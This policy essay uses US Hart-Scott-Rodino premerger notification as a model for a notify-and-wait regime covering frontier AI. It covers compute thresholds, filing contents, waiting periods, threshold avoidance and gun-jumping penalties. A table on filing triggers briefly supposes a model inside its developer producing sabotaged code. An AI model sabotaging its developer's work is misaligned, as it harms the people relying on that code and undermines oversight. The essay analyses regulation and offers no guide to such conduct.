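# Premerger notification with waiting periods as a model for frontier AI notification

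## Three levels of oversight and where notify-and-wait fits

Premerger notification is a rule of competition law that requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then wait before completing it. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) imposes this duty. Every filing goes to both antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, which usually have 30 days to act. If they do nothing in that time, the companies may merge. A similar rule could in principle apply to the most capable AI models. A developer would give notice before training or releasing one, wait, and go ahead unless a regulator stepped in.

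### Frontier models and training compute

Frontier AI models are large neural networks, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each contains a very large set of numbers called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes weights as the parameters that scale the signals passing between the network's artificial neurons, and so determine how an input becomes an output. During training, the developer's computers run vast amounts of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights, and computers powerful enough to run them, has the model.

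Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. Laws often set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. The threshold is a total for the whole run, not a speed, although CSIS describes the unit as operations per second.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, a frontier developer is a company that trains one, and an entrant is a company about to train or release its first model above the legal line. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also include danger in their definition of a frontier model. They define it as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public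 safety. They chose "could" because a developer may not know what a model can do until long after training it. They acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested large training compute as an initial test for which models to cover. A footnote gives a figure of 10^26, perhaps more than had been used to train any model by 2023.

Compute is a practical measure for an advance-notice rule because a developer has to budget for it before the run begins, much as merging companies know the price of their deal. Like price, it measures size rather than harm. Better data or a new algorithm can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

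### Reporting, waiting and licensing

Under a reporting-only rule, a developer must give the regulator information, such as how it manages catastrophic risks, but never has to wait for an answer. A notify-and-wait rule adds a standstill, a fixed period during which the developer may not carry out the notified act. When the period ends, the developer may act unless the regulator has intervened. Licensing, also called prior approval, forbids the act until the regulator approves it.

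US merger control has used all three levels. In 1969 the FTC set up its own merger reporting programme, but it had no power to make companies wait, as Baer (1996), then director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, recalled in a speech for the HSR Act's twentieth anniversary. The HSR Act added a waiting period. Certain bank mergers already needed an agency's approval under banking law, which is a form of licensing, so the House bill of 1976 exempted them from the new notice (Congressional Record, 1976).

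| | May the company act before the regulator responds? | What does silence mean? | Who must go to court or prove the case? | Example from US merger control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting-only rule | Yes | Nothing; the company was free to act anyway | The regulator, often after the act | The FTC's 1969 programme |
| Notify-and-wait rule | No, not until the wait ends | The company may proceed | The regulator, before the act if it wants to prevent it | The HSR Act |
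| Licensing | No | The company must go on waiting | The company must satisfy the regulator, and must sue if it wants to contest a refusal | Approval of certain bank mergers |

The effect of a regulator's silence matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Under a licensing rule, a company must wait until the regulator acts on its application, but under a notify-and-wait rule it may proceed on the due date even if nobody has read its notice. This outcome is known as clearance by silence. A statute that requires a "licence" but grants it automatically when the regulator misses a deadline is in substance a notify-and-wait rule.

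In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues discussed both reporting duties and licensing as options for frontier models, and OpenAI publicly advocated licensing. US states have since adopted rules closer to reporting than to licensing. CSIS found that the bills that had become law by mid-2026 were the more modest ones, which mainly required developers to write and publish safety frameworks, while more demanding proposals had failed.

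### Why Congress added a wait

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which Congress strengthened in 1950, has long prohibited mergers that may substantially lessen competition. But companies did not originally have to notify the US government before merging, and antitrust agencies often sued after a deal had closed.

*United States v. El Paso Natural Gas* became the standard example of what followed. El Paso was the only supplier of natural gas to California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which already ran a line from New Mexico to the Pacific Northwest, wanted to sell its surplus gas to Californian customers, and El Paso bought the company. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ruled for the government. It ordered El Paso to divest the company "without delay", but the divestiture took ten more years.

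Peter Rodino, the Act's principal sponsor in the House, told his colleagues on 2 August 1976 that the case had gone to the Supreme Court six times and that El Paso had used 30 attorneys against the government's one. Over those years, he said, El Paso made illegal profits of $24,000 a day and never had to give them up. That is almost $9 million a year, close to the $10 million estimate Baer cites. A company in El Paso's position had a strong financial incentive to prolong the case, even if it expected to lose.

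Even a company that wanted to obey a divestiture order might have little left to hand over. During the lawsuit, the buyer would have sold or replaced the target's plant, merged its sales operation into its own, and moved or dismissed its staff. Rodino compared separating the firms to trying to "unscramble an omelet".

One lawsuit, chosen because it went so badly, is weak evidence about the rest. The economist Kenneth Elzinga studied a larger group in his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), and then in a 1969 article, *The Antimerger Law*. For the thesis, he sampled 39 cases that the government had won or the companies had settled, and went through the agencies' dockets and compliance reports to find out what happened next. He judged each remedy mainly by whether it produced a viable, independent firm. He graded the outcomes as successful in six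 cases, sufficient in four, deficient in eight and unsuccessful in 21. The remedy therefore fell short in 29 of the 39 cases, or about 74%.

Baer puts the failures at 90%, but that figure depends on a stricter grading that also counts long delay as failure. Only four outcomes were good by that standard. In three of them, the government had stopped the merger before it closed. The fourth was a stock purchase, which can leave the target company intact.

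Elzinga attributed the failures to the difficulty of rebuilding a firm that another had absorbed, deciding which parts of it to sell, and finding a suitable buyer. The government often gave up on separation and accepted orders restricting how the merged company did business. He judged these orders ineffective, hard to enforce, or both. On average, five and a half years passed between acquisition and divestiture. The government had won these cases, but most of the wins did not restore competition. That finding rests on one economist's judgement, and the sample excludes mergers that the government never challenged.

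The agencies could act sooner by asking a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps the companies apart until trial. According to a study that Baer cites, the government challenged 167 mergers from 1956 to 1971 but sought a preliminary injunction in only 50 of those cases. Baer infers that in close to 70% of the cases the government found out too late. His inference goes somewhat beyond the figures, since the agencies may have had other reasons for not seeking an injunction. He was also defending a programme that he helped to run.

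The FTC's experience after 1969 is better evidence that notice alone was not enough. Companies had to report their mergers, but they could complete them while the FTC was still investigating, and they had no reason to answer its questions quickly. The FTC could know about a deal and still be unable to prepare a case before it closed. This may be the most useful episode in the history for AI policy, because a reporting-only rule failed at the job for which Congress later wrote a notify-and-wait rule.

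The Senate also considered a stronger provision, an automatic injunction that the agencies could have invoked to block a merger, according to a memo to President Ford in the Ford Library's *Congressional* file on the antitrust bill. The administration and others strongly opposed it, and the Senate's revised text replaced it with the House's narrower provision, which required 30 days' notice with a possible 20-day extension. The compromise gave the agencies time, but they still had to persuade a judge to block a merger.

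The notice requirement itself was hardly controversial by then. The House had unanimously passed a similar measure in 1957, with President Eisenhower's support. Rodino expected the 1976 bill to cover only about the 150 largest mergers a year, the ones hardest to undo. Companies reported 861 mergers in fiscal year 1979, the first full year of reporting under the Act.

Baer's favourite example of the change is another gas pipeline case. In 1995 Questar, the only company transporting natural gas to Salt Lake City, planned to buy half of Kern River, its one possible competitor there. The FTC learned of the deal through an HSR filing and found evidence that Questar had already cut prices to some large customers to keep them from switching. It authorised a suit for a preliminary injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. The matter took months, while El Paso had taken 17 years. Baer picked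 the case to make that contrast, so it shows the procedure at its best rather than its usual results.

### The HSR sequence

Both companies file with both agencies and may not complete the merger during an initial waiting period, usually 30 days. If neither agency wants to pursue the matter, the companies can close once the period runs out or the agencies end it early (early termination). If an agency wants a closer look, it issues a second request, a demand for more documents and data. The companies then cannot merge until they have complied and a final waiting period, typically another 30 days, has passed. By then the agency must decide whether to end its investigation, settle for changes to the deal or ask a court to block it. The companies can abandon the deal at any stage, and they can merge if no court stops them. The agencies may still challenge a merger after it has gone through this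 process and closed, and they may also challenge one too small to require a filing (Collins 2026, *The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*).

### What a developer can and cannot take back

The case for a similar wait in AI rests on the same concern about acts that are hard to reverse, and its strength depends on how a developer releases a model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Others host the model, keeping the weights on computers they control and letting customers send requests over the internet.

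No one can recall published weights. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under terms that forbade passing them on. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. The divestiture order in El Paso, though slow, bound a single company that the court could find, whereas an order to withdraw published weights would have to reach everyone who had kept a copy. On this point, the argument for acting beforehand is stronger for AI than for mergers.

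The case for a standstill on release is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can switch off access. Governments can also restrict access. CSIS reports that in June 2026 a US export control directive blocked non-US citizens from using two models made by Anthropic. But withdrawing a model does not undo harm that users have already done, and it may not stop the capability from spreading. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used sample answers from an OpenAI model to adapt LLaMA into a rough imitation of ChatGPT, called Alpaca, for less than $600. They later took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for reproducing it stayed on a public website. Anderljung and colleagues also point out that thieves can steal a model's weights before release. A standstill on release would not prevent this, so a government worried mainly about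 theft would have to intervene earlier, before or during training.

### The missing legal test

Reversibility is a difference of degree. A larger difference is what the regulator would do with the time. In 1976 the law already defined a bad merger, and Rodino assured the House that his bill made "no changes in the substantive law of mergers". Collins likewise treats the HSR Act as purely procedural. Baer says the government was winning about 90% of its merger cases in the years before the Act. Congress could therefore fix the timing without changing the rest of the law.

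AI regulators have no equivalent of Section 7. CSIS finds four duties recurring across the frameworks it compares: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and mitigate them. None of these gives a judge a standard for deciding which models are too dangerous to release. US bills do define catastrophic harm, typically as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but the definition doesn't specify how likely an unreleased model must be to cause that harm before its release can be blocked. Anderljung and colleagues list setting safety standards first among their building blocks for regulation, ahead of reporting and enforcement. Without such a standard, a regulator could find a model alarming during its 30-day review and still have no law under which to block its release.

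## What must be notified, and what the filing contains

With or without a legal test for dangerous models, a notify-and-wait rule needs a trigger, meaning the event and size threshold that make a filing compulsory. For mergers, the event is one company's planned acquisition of another's shares or assets, which is easy to identify. The size threshold is more complicated because Congress combined two tests.

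### The HSR trigger

The size-of-transaction test comes first. Since February 2026, companies have had to report a deal only if it would leave the buyer holding more than $133.9 million of the target's voting shares and assets, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). They must report a deal above $535.5 million however small either company is, unless an exemption applies. Deals between those two figures are reportable only if they also meet a size-of-person test, which broadly requires one side to have annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million.

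Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 18a*, when a large buyer acquires a smaller target outside manufacturing, only the target's assets, not its sales, count towards the lower figure. A large company could therefore buy a software start-up with $20 million in assets and $50 million in annual sales for $500 million without having to file.

The transaction test covers everything the buyer would hold after the deal, including shares that it or its affiliates already own. This stops a buyer from avoiding the threshold by purchasing a company in stages. The FTC adjusts the dollar thresholds each year in line with gross national product, which has raised the original $50 million to $133.9 million. Reportable deals make up around 15 to 20% of US deal activity, according to FTC analysis cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger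 Review* (2026).

The statute exempts ordinary purchases of goods and property, bonds and loans that carry no votes, further purchases by a buyer that already owns half the voting shares, and transfers to or from government bodies. A buyer may acquire up to 10% of a company's voting shares without filing if the purchase is solely an investment. That exemption depends on the buyer's purpose, which is harder to check than a price. The FTC can add exemptions by rule for deals that are unlikely to violate antitrust law, if the Justice Department agrees.

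The buyer pays a fee that rises in six steps, from $35,000 for deals below $189.6 million to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more. The fee is always less than 0.06% of the deal's value. The filing is confidential. It is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the agencies may not publish it except where it is relevant to an administrative or court proceeding, though Congress can still see it.

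### The dispute over the form

The Act leaves the contents of the form to the FTC, which must require whatever is "necessary and appropriate" for the agencies to determine whether a deal may violate antitrust law. The form changed little for decades. In June 2023 the FTC proposed an expansion that would have raised the average preparation time from 37 hours to 144. It then dropped some of the proposed items, including drafts of the deal documents and classifications of the companies' employees.

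The FTC estimated that the version that took effect on 10 February 2025 needed 105 hours on average, according to Skadden's *Federal District Court in Texas Tosses FTC's 2025 HSR Filing Rules* (2026). For deals between competitors, or between a supplier and its customer, the increase over the previous version alone averaged 121 hours, according to *FTC Significantly Revises Its Premerger Notification Requirements While Departing from Original Proposal*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Companies now had to describe their supply relationships, products still in development, certain acquisitions of the previous five years, and the people who could influence the merged company's decisions.

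Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and on 12 February 2026 the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the new form in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). As the Congressional Research Service explains, the judge read "necessary and appropriate" to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. The costs were about $139.3 million a year. The FTC had claimed that the form would help it catch more harmful mergers and save staff time, but the judge found neither benefit substantiated. The FTC had not identified one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented. And because 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation, every filer would pay for a benefit that could arise in at most 8% of cases.

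The demand for an example is hard to meet because a harmful merger that the old form missed would have left little evidence. Proving it illegal would have required an investigation that nobody opened. Still, the agencies can investigate mergers after they close, and they had 46 years to find an example.

In March 2026 the two agencies sought that evidence through the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), which asked the public for examples of harmful deals that had escaped closer review under the old form. It also asked whether fewer second requests for harmless deals would make up for the longer filing. The agencies' staff had reviewed more than 3,000 filings on the new form by then, so comparing second requests before and after February 2025 could answer that question better than opinion from either side.

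Supporters of the expansion argue that the old form no longer suits modern deals. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stronger enforcement, described a consensus that the old form was outdated in *AAI Urges FTC to Vigorously Defend Rule Revising Merger Filing Form* (2026). Technology companies opposed the expansion. Hedger (2026), writing for their trade association in *HSR Comments of NetChoice on Docket ID FTC-2026-0298-0001*, argued that the longer form did not fit the text of the Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, listed deficiencies in the form in its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) and warned that narrowing the Act's real estate exemptions could hamper the building of AI data centres.

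The old form is back in use. The appeals court has put the FTC's appeal on hold until the end of 2026, and the agencies said in May that they aimed to publish any new proposal by then, according to Paul, Weiss's *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review* (2026). An AI regulator that had to design its own form under similar statutory wording would face the same kind of lawsuit, with no past cases to cite. Congress could avoid much of that risk by listing the form's core contents in the statute. It did this on a small scale in 2022 by requiring merging companies to report subsidies from certain foreign entities.

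### What thresholds do to behaviour

A threshold also affects the companies that stay below it. In 2001 Congress raised the minimum deal size for reporting from $15 million to $50 million, which exempted a large group of mergers. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change as a natural experiment. He applied difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an affected group and an unaffected group change over the same period. The newly exempt deals were the affected group, and larger deals, which companies still had to report, were the comparison group used to account for wider market trends.

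Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply, and Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. If he is right, the old rule deterred mergers that never appeared in enforcement statistics, so counting blocked deals understates what notification achieves.

Wollmann lacked the data to test whether the extra mergers did harm, as Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) pointed out. Some may have been harmless deals that companies had avoided because of the cost and delay of filing. But the cost and delay should deter mergers of every kind, so they do not easily explain a surge in mergers between competitors, who had the most to fear from a review. In *How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study of dialysis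 clinics, Wollmann argues that small deals can do serious damage where markets are local, and that some escape a challenge merely because they are exempt from filing.

Companies can also adjust a deal to keep it below the reporting threshold. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, studied drug companies that bought firms with medicines still in development. Buyers were less likely to continue a project when it overlapped with a product they already sold. The paper estimated that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were "killer acquisitions", made to shut down a future competitor. These deals occurred disproportionately just below the threshold. The clustering is only indirect evidence of intent, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

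Staying below the notification threshold can be worthwhile even if the gain is modest. In 2020 the agencies investigated 169 of 1,637 reported mergers, including about 8.4% of those within $50 million above the threshold, according to *Stealth Mergers* (2024). A company that lowered the deal price slightly to fall below the threshold could remove a roughly one-in-twelve risk of investigation.

A frontier developer could do the same and give up even less. Stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would cut its compute by 1% and hardly change the model.

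### Avoidance by structure

Companies may lawfully price a deal just below the threshold, even expressly to avoid filing, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains in *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). But they may not disguise a reportable deal, because under HSR rule 801.90 the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use to avoid the Act, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

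The agencies have rarely used the rule, and mostly in clear cases. In the late 1980s, some investors wanted to build stakes in companies without alerting the companies. An investor would buy shares up to the filing threshold, an investment bank would buy more, and an option agreement would let the investor take over the bank's shares later. Formally, neither held enough shares to have to file. The government treated the bank as the investor's agent and obtained settlements.

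Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business was more elaborate. Toshiba needed the proceeds before its financial year ended in March 2016, too soon for an HSR review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and a set of options, while a new holding company took the voting shares for a nominal sum. Canon filed, received clearance and exercised the options that December. The agencies argued that Canon had effectively owned the business since March, because it alone stood to gain or lose from the company's performance. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $2.5 million each, together less than 0.1% of the price, which is a small penalty for a nine-month head start.

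FTC staff later reduced the rule to whether the benefit that motivated the deal's structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want cash quickly, but it got it quickly only because Canon filed late.

Nvidia's deal with Groq is harder to fit under the rule. Groq designs chips for running trained AI models and competes with Nvidia in that market. On 24 December 2025 the companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire many of its key employees, including its founder and chief executive. *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal* (2026) puts the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Either figure is more than 120 times the HSR threshold. The companies still filed nothing, because the licence was non-exclusive,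 which left Groq free to license the same technology to others. The FTC office that administers the rules has long held that such a licence is not an asset, and hiring people is not an acquisition.

The two senators wrote that the deal appeared structured to evade antitrust scrutiny. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department had opened an investigation into whether it was, and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Groq is still in business, but without its founder and senior engineers, and has been raising $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

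HSF Kramer argues that rule 801.90 does not reach such deals because nobody acted as a hidden agent or paid early for something that would need clearance later, and ownership did not shift after a review. The firm allows that a licence could be exclusive in practice, for example if the licensor dissolved after granting it. The argument looks strong under current law. The rule lets the agencies look past a deal's form to its substance, but the substance must still be a reportable acquisition, and the FTC's own definitions leave out licences and hiring. To challenge such a deal, the agencies would have to rely on ordinary antitrust law.

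Changing the definitions would be more direct, and the agencies are considering it. In their March request, they described licence-and-hire deals that leave a company intact "but not competitively viable". ITIF calls the concern speculative. The dispute suggests that an AI rule should not rely on a general ban on evasion to make up for a narrow definition of the notifiable act.

### Which event should start an AI filing

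One filing before closing is enough for a merger because most of the harm comes afterward. A model, however, can do harm at several points, and the regulator can learn more about it at each later point. The comparison below assumes the developer files just before the event that triggers the filing, or as soon as the run ends if the trigger is finished training.

| Event | What the regulator could learn | What harm could already have happened |
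|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | The developer's identity, computing plans, security and testing plans, with only forecasts of the model's abilities | None from this model |
| Finished training | Early test results from the actual model | Theft of the weights, or an accident during training or testing |
| First internal use | Fuller test results, and the tasks and computer access planned for the model | The same, with more time for theft |
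| Outside release | The fullest test results, the safeguards for customers, and a record of internal use | Damage by a model at work inside the company, such as faulty or sabotaged code |
| Major update | Differences from the earlier version, and experience with real users | Any harm from the earlier version, including misuse by customers |

A filing before training comes early enough to improve security against theft, but the regulator would have only a plan to review. It could ask who guards the computers and when the developer will pause training to run tests, but it could not tell whether the finished model would be dangerous. A standstill at this point would also leave expensive chips idle during the review.

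The end of training is hard to define, though it seems a natural moment to examine the model itself. After the main run, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problems, and they may repeat this many times. A company could therefore postpone its filing by continuing to train.

First internal use is closer to when risk begins, especially if the model will write the company's software or operate its computers. The rule would need an exception for contained testing, because otherwise the standstill would prevent the developer from producing the evidence the regulator needs. It would also be difficult to enforce, because a developer can put a model to work in its own offices without any outsider noticing, while a merger involves two companies, their lawyers and often their shareholders. The regulator would depend on computer logs, inspections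 and employees willing to report a breach.

Release is much easier to observe, and for published weights it is the last moment when a standstill can help. A rule should count access by any outside customer as a release. Otherwise, a developer could call its first thousand customers testers and file only after they had used the model for months.

Two filings would work better than one. A developer could send a brief notice before a large training run and a fuller filing before first internal use or outside release, whichever came first. Only the fuller filing would start a waiting period. Applying the waiting period to internal use would slow the company's own engineering and research, and would cover models it never intended to sell. Whether that delay is justified depends largely on how much damage a model can do inside the company that made it. If that risk is small, a waiting period before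 release alone would be better because it is simpler and easier to enforce.

Updates need their own rule. The antitrust agencies already have trouble with deals that change during a review. Companies sometimes offer to sell part of the business late in an investigation, or after the government has sued, and the FTC complains that it has no way to extend the waiting period to examine the altered deal. With AI this would happen constantly, since the model a developer releases on day 31 may differ from the one it described on day 1. Each filing should therefore identify a fixed version, and the rule should state which changes require a new filing. These could include a large amount of further training, the removal of a safeguard, new access to outside computer systems, and publication of the weights of a model previously offered only as a hosted service. The regulator should measure changes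 against the last version it reviewed, much as the HSR Act applies to a buyer's total holdings, so that a developer can't avoid review by splitting a large change into many small updates.

### Compute, spending and capability

Developers know their training compute in advance, but they could avoid a threshold based on it by splitting training into separate runs. A company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stop, and later continue with another 6 × 10^25. Each run would be below a threshold of 10^26, but the finished model would have used 1.2 × 10^26. A threshold closes that gap if it counts all the compute used to train the model's weights, including compute another company used before the developer adopted them.

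If the threshold counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors, anyone who makes a small adjustment to a published frontier model would exceed it, so the rule would also need a minimum amount of new training. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is harder to handle. Developers could use it to avoid filing if the larger model's compute is excluded, but including that compute would bring the regulator filings about many small, harmless models.

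Companies could also divide the work among themselves. In 1987 Beazer, a British construction company, bought shares in the American firm Koppers, keeping its holding just below the filing threshold, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. No partner held half of the partnership, so it had no parent company whose size would count, and it made no filing. Beazer later paid $760,000 to settle the case. Several AI companies could set up a similar venture to train a model that none of them controlled. A developer might also license a finished model and hire the team that built it, without training anything itself. According to The Next Web, Nvidia paid the AI company Poolside $6 billion to license its technology for building models and hired 109 of its staff. An AI rule should therefore require a filing from whoever is about to use or release the model, as well as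 from whoever trained it.

A spending threshold would resemble the HSR test most closely, and auditors know how to check spending. But accounting choices would determine who had to file. The training run described earlier, on 10,000 chips for 116 days, takes about 28 million chip-hours. A start-up that rented the chips at an illustrative $2 an hour would spend about $56 million. A company that owned its chips and charged itself $1 an hour would record $28 million for the same run. A $50 million threshold would require the start-up to file but not its larger competitor. As chip prices fell, developers could also use more compute each year without having to file.

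Capability is the trigger closest to what the regulator cares about. A rule might require a filing for any model that can give substantial help with building a biological weapon or breaking into a protected network. But a developer learns this only by testing, and it could avoid the threshold by testing less, choosing easy tests, or making little effort to draw out the model's full ability. Independent tests would help, but someone would first have to choose which models to test. Capability therefore works badly as a trigger for training notifications and better as a reason for deep review after a filing. A capability threshold could also cover a specialised model that needs little compute but still matters, as Wollmann's small mergers could matter in a local market.

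On balance, compute is the best of the three for deciding who must file first. A compute threshold needs more frequent revision than the HSR thresholds, and economic growth doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower it. A threshold meant to track the most capable models should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to catch a fixed level of danger should fall as better methods produce the same abilities with less compute. Congress would have to choose between those purposes or leave the choice to the regulator.

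The size-of-person test should not carry over to AI. It is based on the assumption that a deal between small companies is unlikely to hurt competition much, but a small company can publish the weights of a dangerous model as easily as a large one. Lower fees or simpler paperwork for small developers would be a safer concession than an exemption.

### A short first filing

The ruling on the HSR form offers a sensible test for the contents: ask every filer only for what the regulator needs in order to decide whether to look further. Most of it should be material that a careful developer already has. For the filing that starts a standstill, that would mean:

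- the developer's name, its parent and affiliates, and an official who can answer questions;
- the exact version of the model, any earlier models from which the developer built or distilled it, and the total training compute with the method of counting;
- the planned act and date, including whether the company will host the model or publish its weights, and what tools and computer systems the model will be able to use;
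- results of tests for the most serious dangers, who ran them, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, and which relevant tests nobody has run;
- the safeguards against misuse, the security protecting the weights, and any serious incidents during training or testing;
- the reports on risk that senior managers received when they decided to go ahead;
- for an update, the changes since the last filing.

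The managers' reports may be the most valuable part of the filing. The company wrote them for its own decision, so they are less likely to be polished for the regulator, and they take almost no effort to attach. A company could respond by putting less in writing, which is a reason to ask for the test results separately. A senior official should sign the filing and certify that it is complete.

The notice before training could be shorter still, a page or two covering the developer, the expected compute, the location of the computers, the security arrangements and when the developer plans to test the model. Neither filing should contain the weights, the training data or the source code. These would add little to a first reading, and storing them in a government office would give thieves another target. If the regulator needs to examine the model directly, it can arrange access during deep review.

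HSR-style confidentiality suits most of this material, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities could help people misuse it. But the statute should name the other government bodies that may see a filing. The antitrust agencies have had to consider asking companies for voluntary waivers before sharing deal information with the Department of War. An AI regulator with 30 days to assess a biological or cyber risk would not have time to negotiate permission whenever it needed an expert from another department.

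## The waiting period and clearance by silence

### The HSR clock

The HSR waiting period begins on the day both antitrust agencies have received completed filings from both companies. Under the U.S. Code, an incomplete filing also counts if it states why information is missing. The period ends on the thirtieth day after receipt, or on the next business day if that day is a weekend or federal holiday. *Merger Control 2025* (Justus, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) explains that the agencies do not send the companies a clearance letter.

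The wait is only 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which a buyer offers cash directly to a company's shareholders for their shares, and for certain sales by bankrupt companies. Delay alone can defeat either kind of deal. A target's managers can use the time to fight off an unwelcome buyer, and a bankrupt company can run out of money. In a tender offer, the waiting period also starts when the buyer files, so a target that opposes the deal can't delay it by withholding its own form.

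Clearance by silence depends on a proper filing. Each company must attach the studies its officers and directors received about the deal's effect on competition. If one is missing, according to Collins, the filing is ineffective and the waiting period never starts. The agencies usually discover the omission much later, when they find the study among documents a company hands over in answer to a second request, and they have made companies refile and repeat the whole process. A company that has already closed the deal may also owe a fine.

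An AI regulator would need to check filings for gaps sooner than merger agencies do, because a developer that published a model's weights on day 31 after a defective filing could not take them back. The regulator might have five working days to reject an incomplete filing. After that, the waiting period would continue unless the developer had concealed something.

Clearance for a merger expires if the companies do not complete the deal within one year after the waiting period ends, a rule the FTC cited when it revised its withdrawal procedure in 2013. Clearance for an AI model should also expire, because people find new uses for a model and build new tools around it, so year-old test results may understate what it can do.

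### Shortening the wait or starting it again

The FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) explains that the agencies may end the wait early in individual cases but must publish a notice each time. Unlike clearance by silence, early termination requires someone to read the filing and decide that it raises no concern. Because early termination takes up staff time and mainly benefits the companies, a busy agency can easily drop it, as the antitrust agencies did from 2021 to 2025. For AI, the regulator should delay the notice until after the model's release, because naming an unreleased model would alert competitors to the launch.

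The buyer can also restart the waiting period by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again. This gives agency staff more time if they have only a question or two left near the end of the 30 days. Otherwise, to keep the deal on hold, they would have to issue a second request, which can take months to answer. According to the National Law Review, the buyer pays no new fee if it refiles within two business days with an updated and newly certified form and the deal has not changed in any material way. It can use the procedure only once. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* adds that free refiling is available only during the initial waiting period and before a second request.

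The same procedure would suit a developer whose test results left one question open. The limit of one refiling would matter even more for AI than for mergers. Without it, an understaffed regulator could tell developers, month after month, to refile or face a deep review (the AI counterpart of a second request). Developers would then in practice be waiting for permission, which would turn the notify-and-wait rule into licensing.

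### What companies may not do during the wait

Merging companies can plan how they will combine, but they must keep their operations separate and run their businesses independently until the waiting period ends. They also need safeguards before sharing competitively sensitive information. One safeguard is a "clean team", a small group that handles the information and keeps it from the people who set prices or deal with customers.

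A buyer can violate the waiting period without owning any of the target's shares. According to Collins, the FTC considers a buyer to have in effect acquired the target once it can exercise a material degree of influence over the target's management. Gaining that influence before the waiting period ends is gun-jumping, which violates the HSR Act whether or not it harms competition.

In January 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay a record penalty for gun-jumping. XCL Resources and Verdun Oil, which were under common management, had agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. XCL and EP were two of the four significant oil producers in Utah's Uinta Basin. The companies filed the notification the Act required, but the government alleged that the buyers immediately took control of much of EP's business.

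Much of the evidence came from the purchase agreement, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025). The agreement required EP to stop work on certain wells immediately and to seek the buyers' approval for any spending above $250,000, even in the ordinary course of business. The companies recognised that the stoppage could make EP break its supply contracts, so the buyers agreed to bear that risk. XCL's employees then began supervising EP's well designs, and some of EP's customers contacted XCL directly about their deliveries. Verdun and EP also coordinated prices for some customers in Texas. The Justice Department noted in *Oil Companies to Pay Record Civil Penalty* that EP stopped drilling while the country was short of crude oil.

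The alleged coordination lasted 94 days, according to Legal Dive, until the companies amended the agreement. The waiting period ran until March 2022, when the FTC settled its separate concerns about competition by requiring the sale of EP's Utah business. The penalty for gun-jumping was $5,684,377, split equally between EP and the buyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia approved it in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), noting that it was below the legal maximum. Because the case settled without a trial, no court tested the allegations.

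When the companies settled, the maximum penalty was $51,744 a day for each violator, or about $4.9 million for 94 days. Counting the two buyers as one, each side paid about 58% of that maximum. Together, the companies paid 0.4% of the deal's price.

The maximum penalty is now $53,088 a day. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented collection of the price data needed for the annual adjustment, as White House budget director Vought (2026) explained in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. Collins counts 72 enforcement actions for all types of HSR violation since the Act began, nearly all of which settled.

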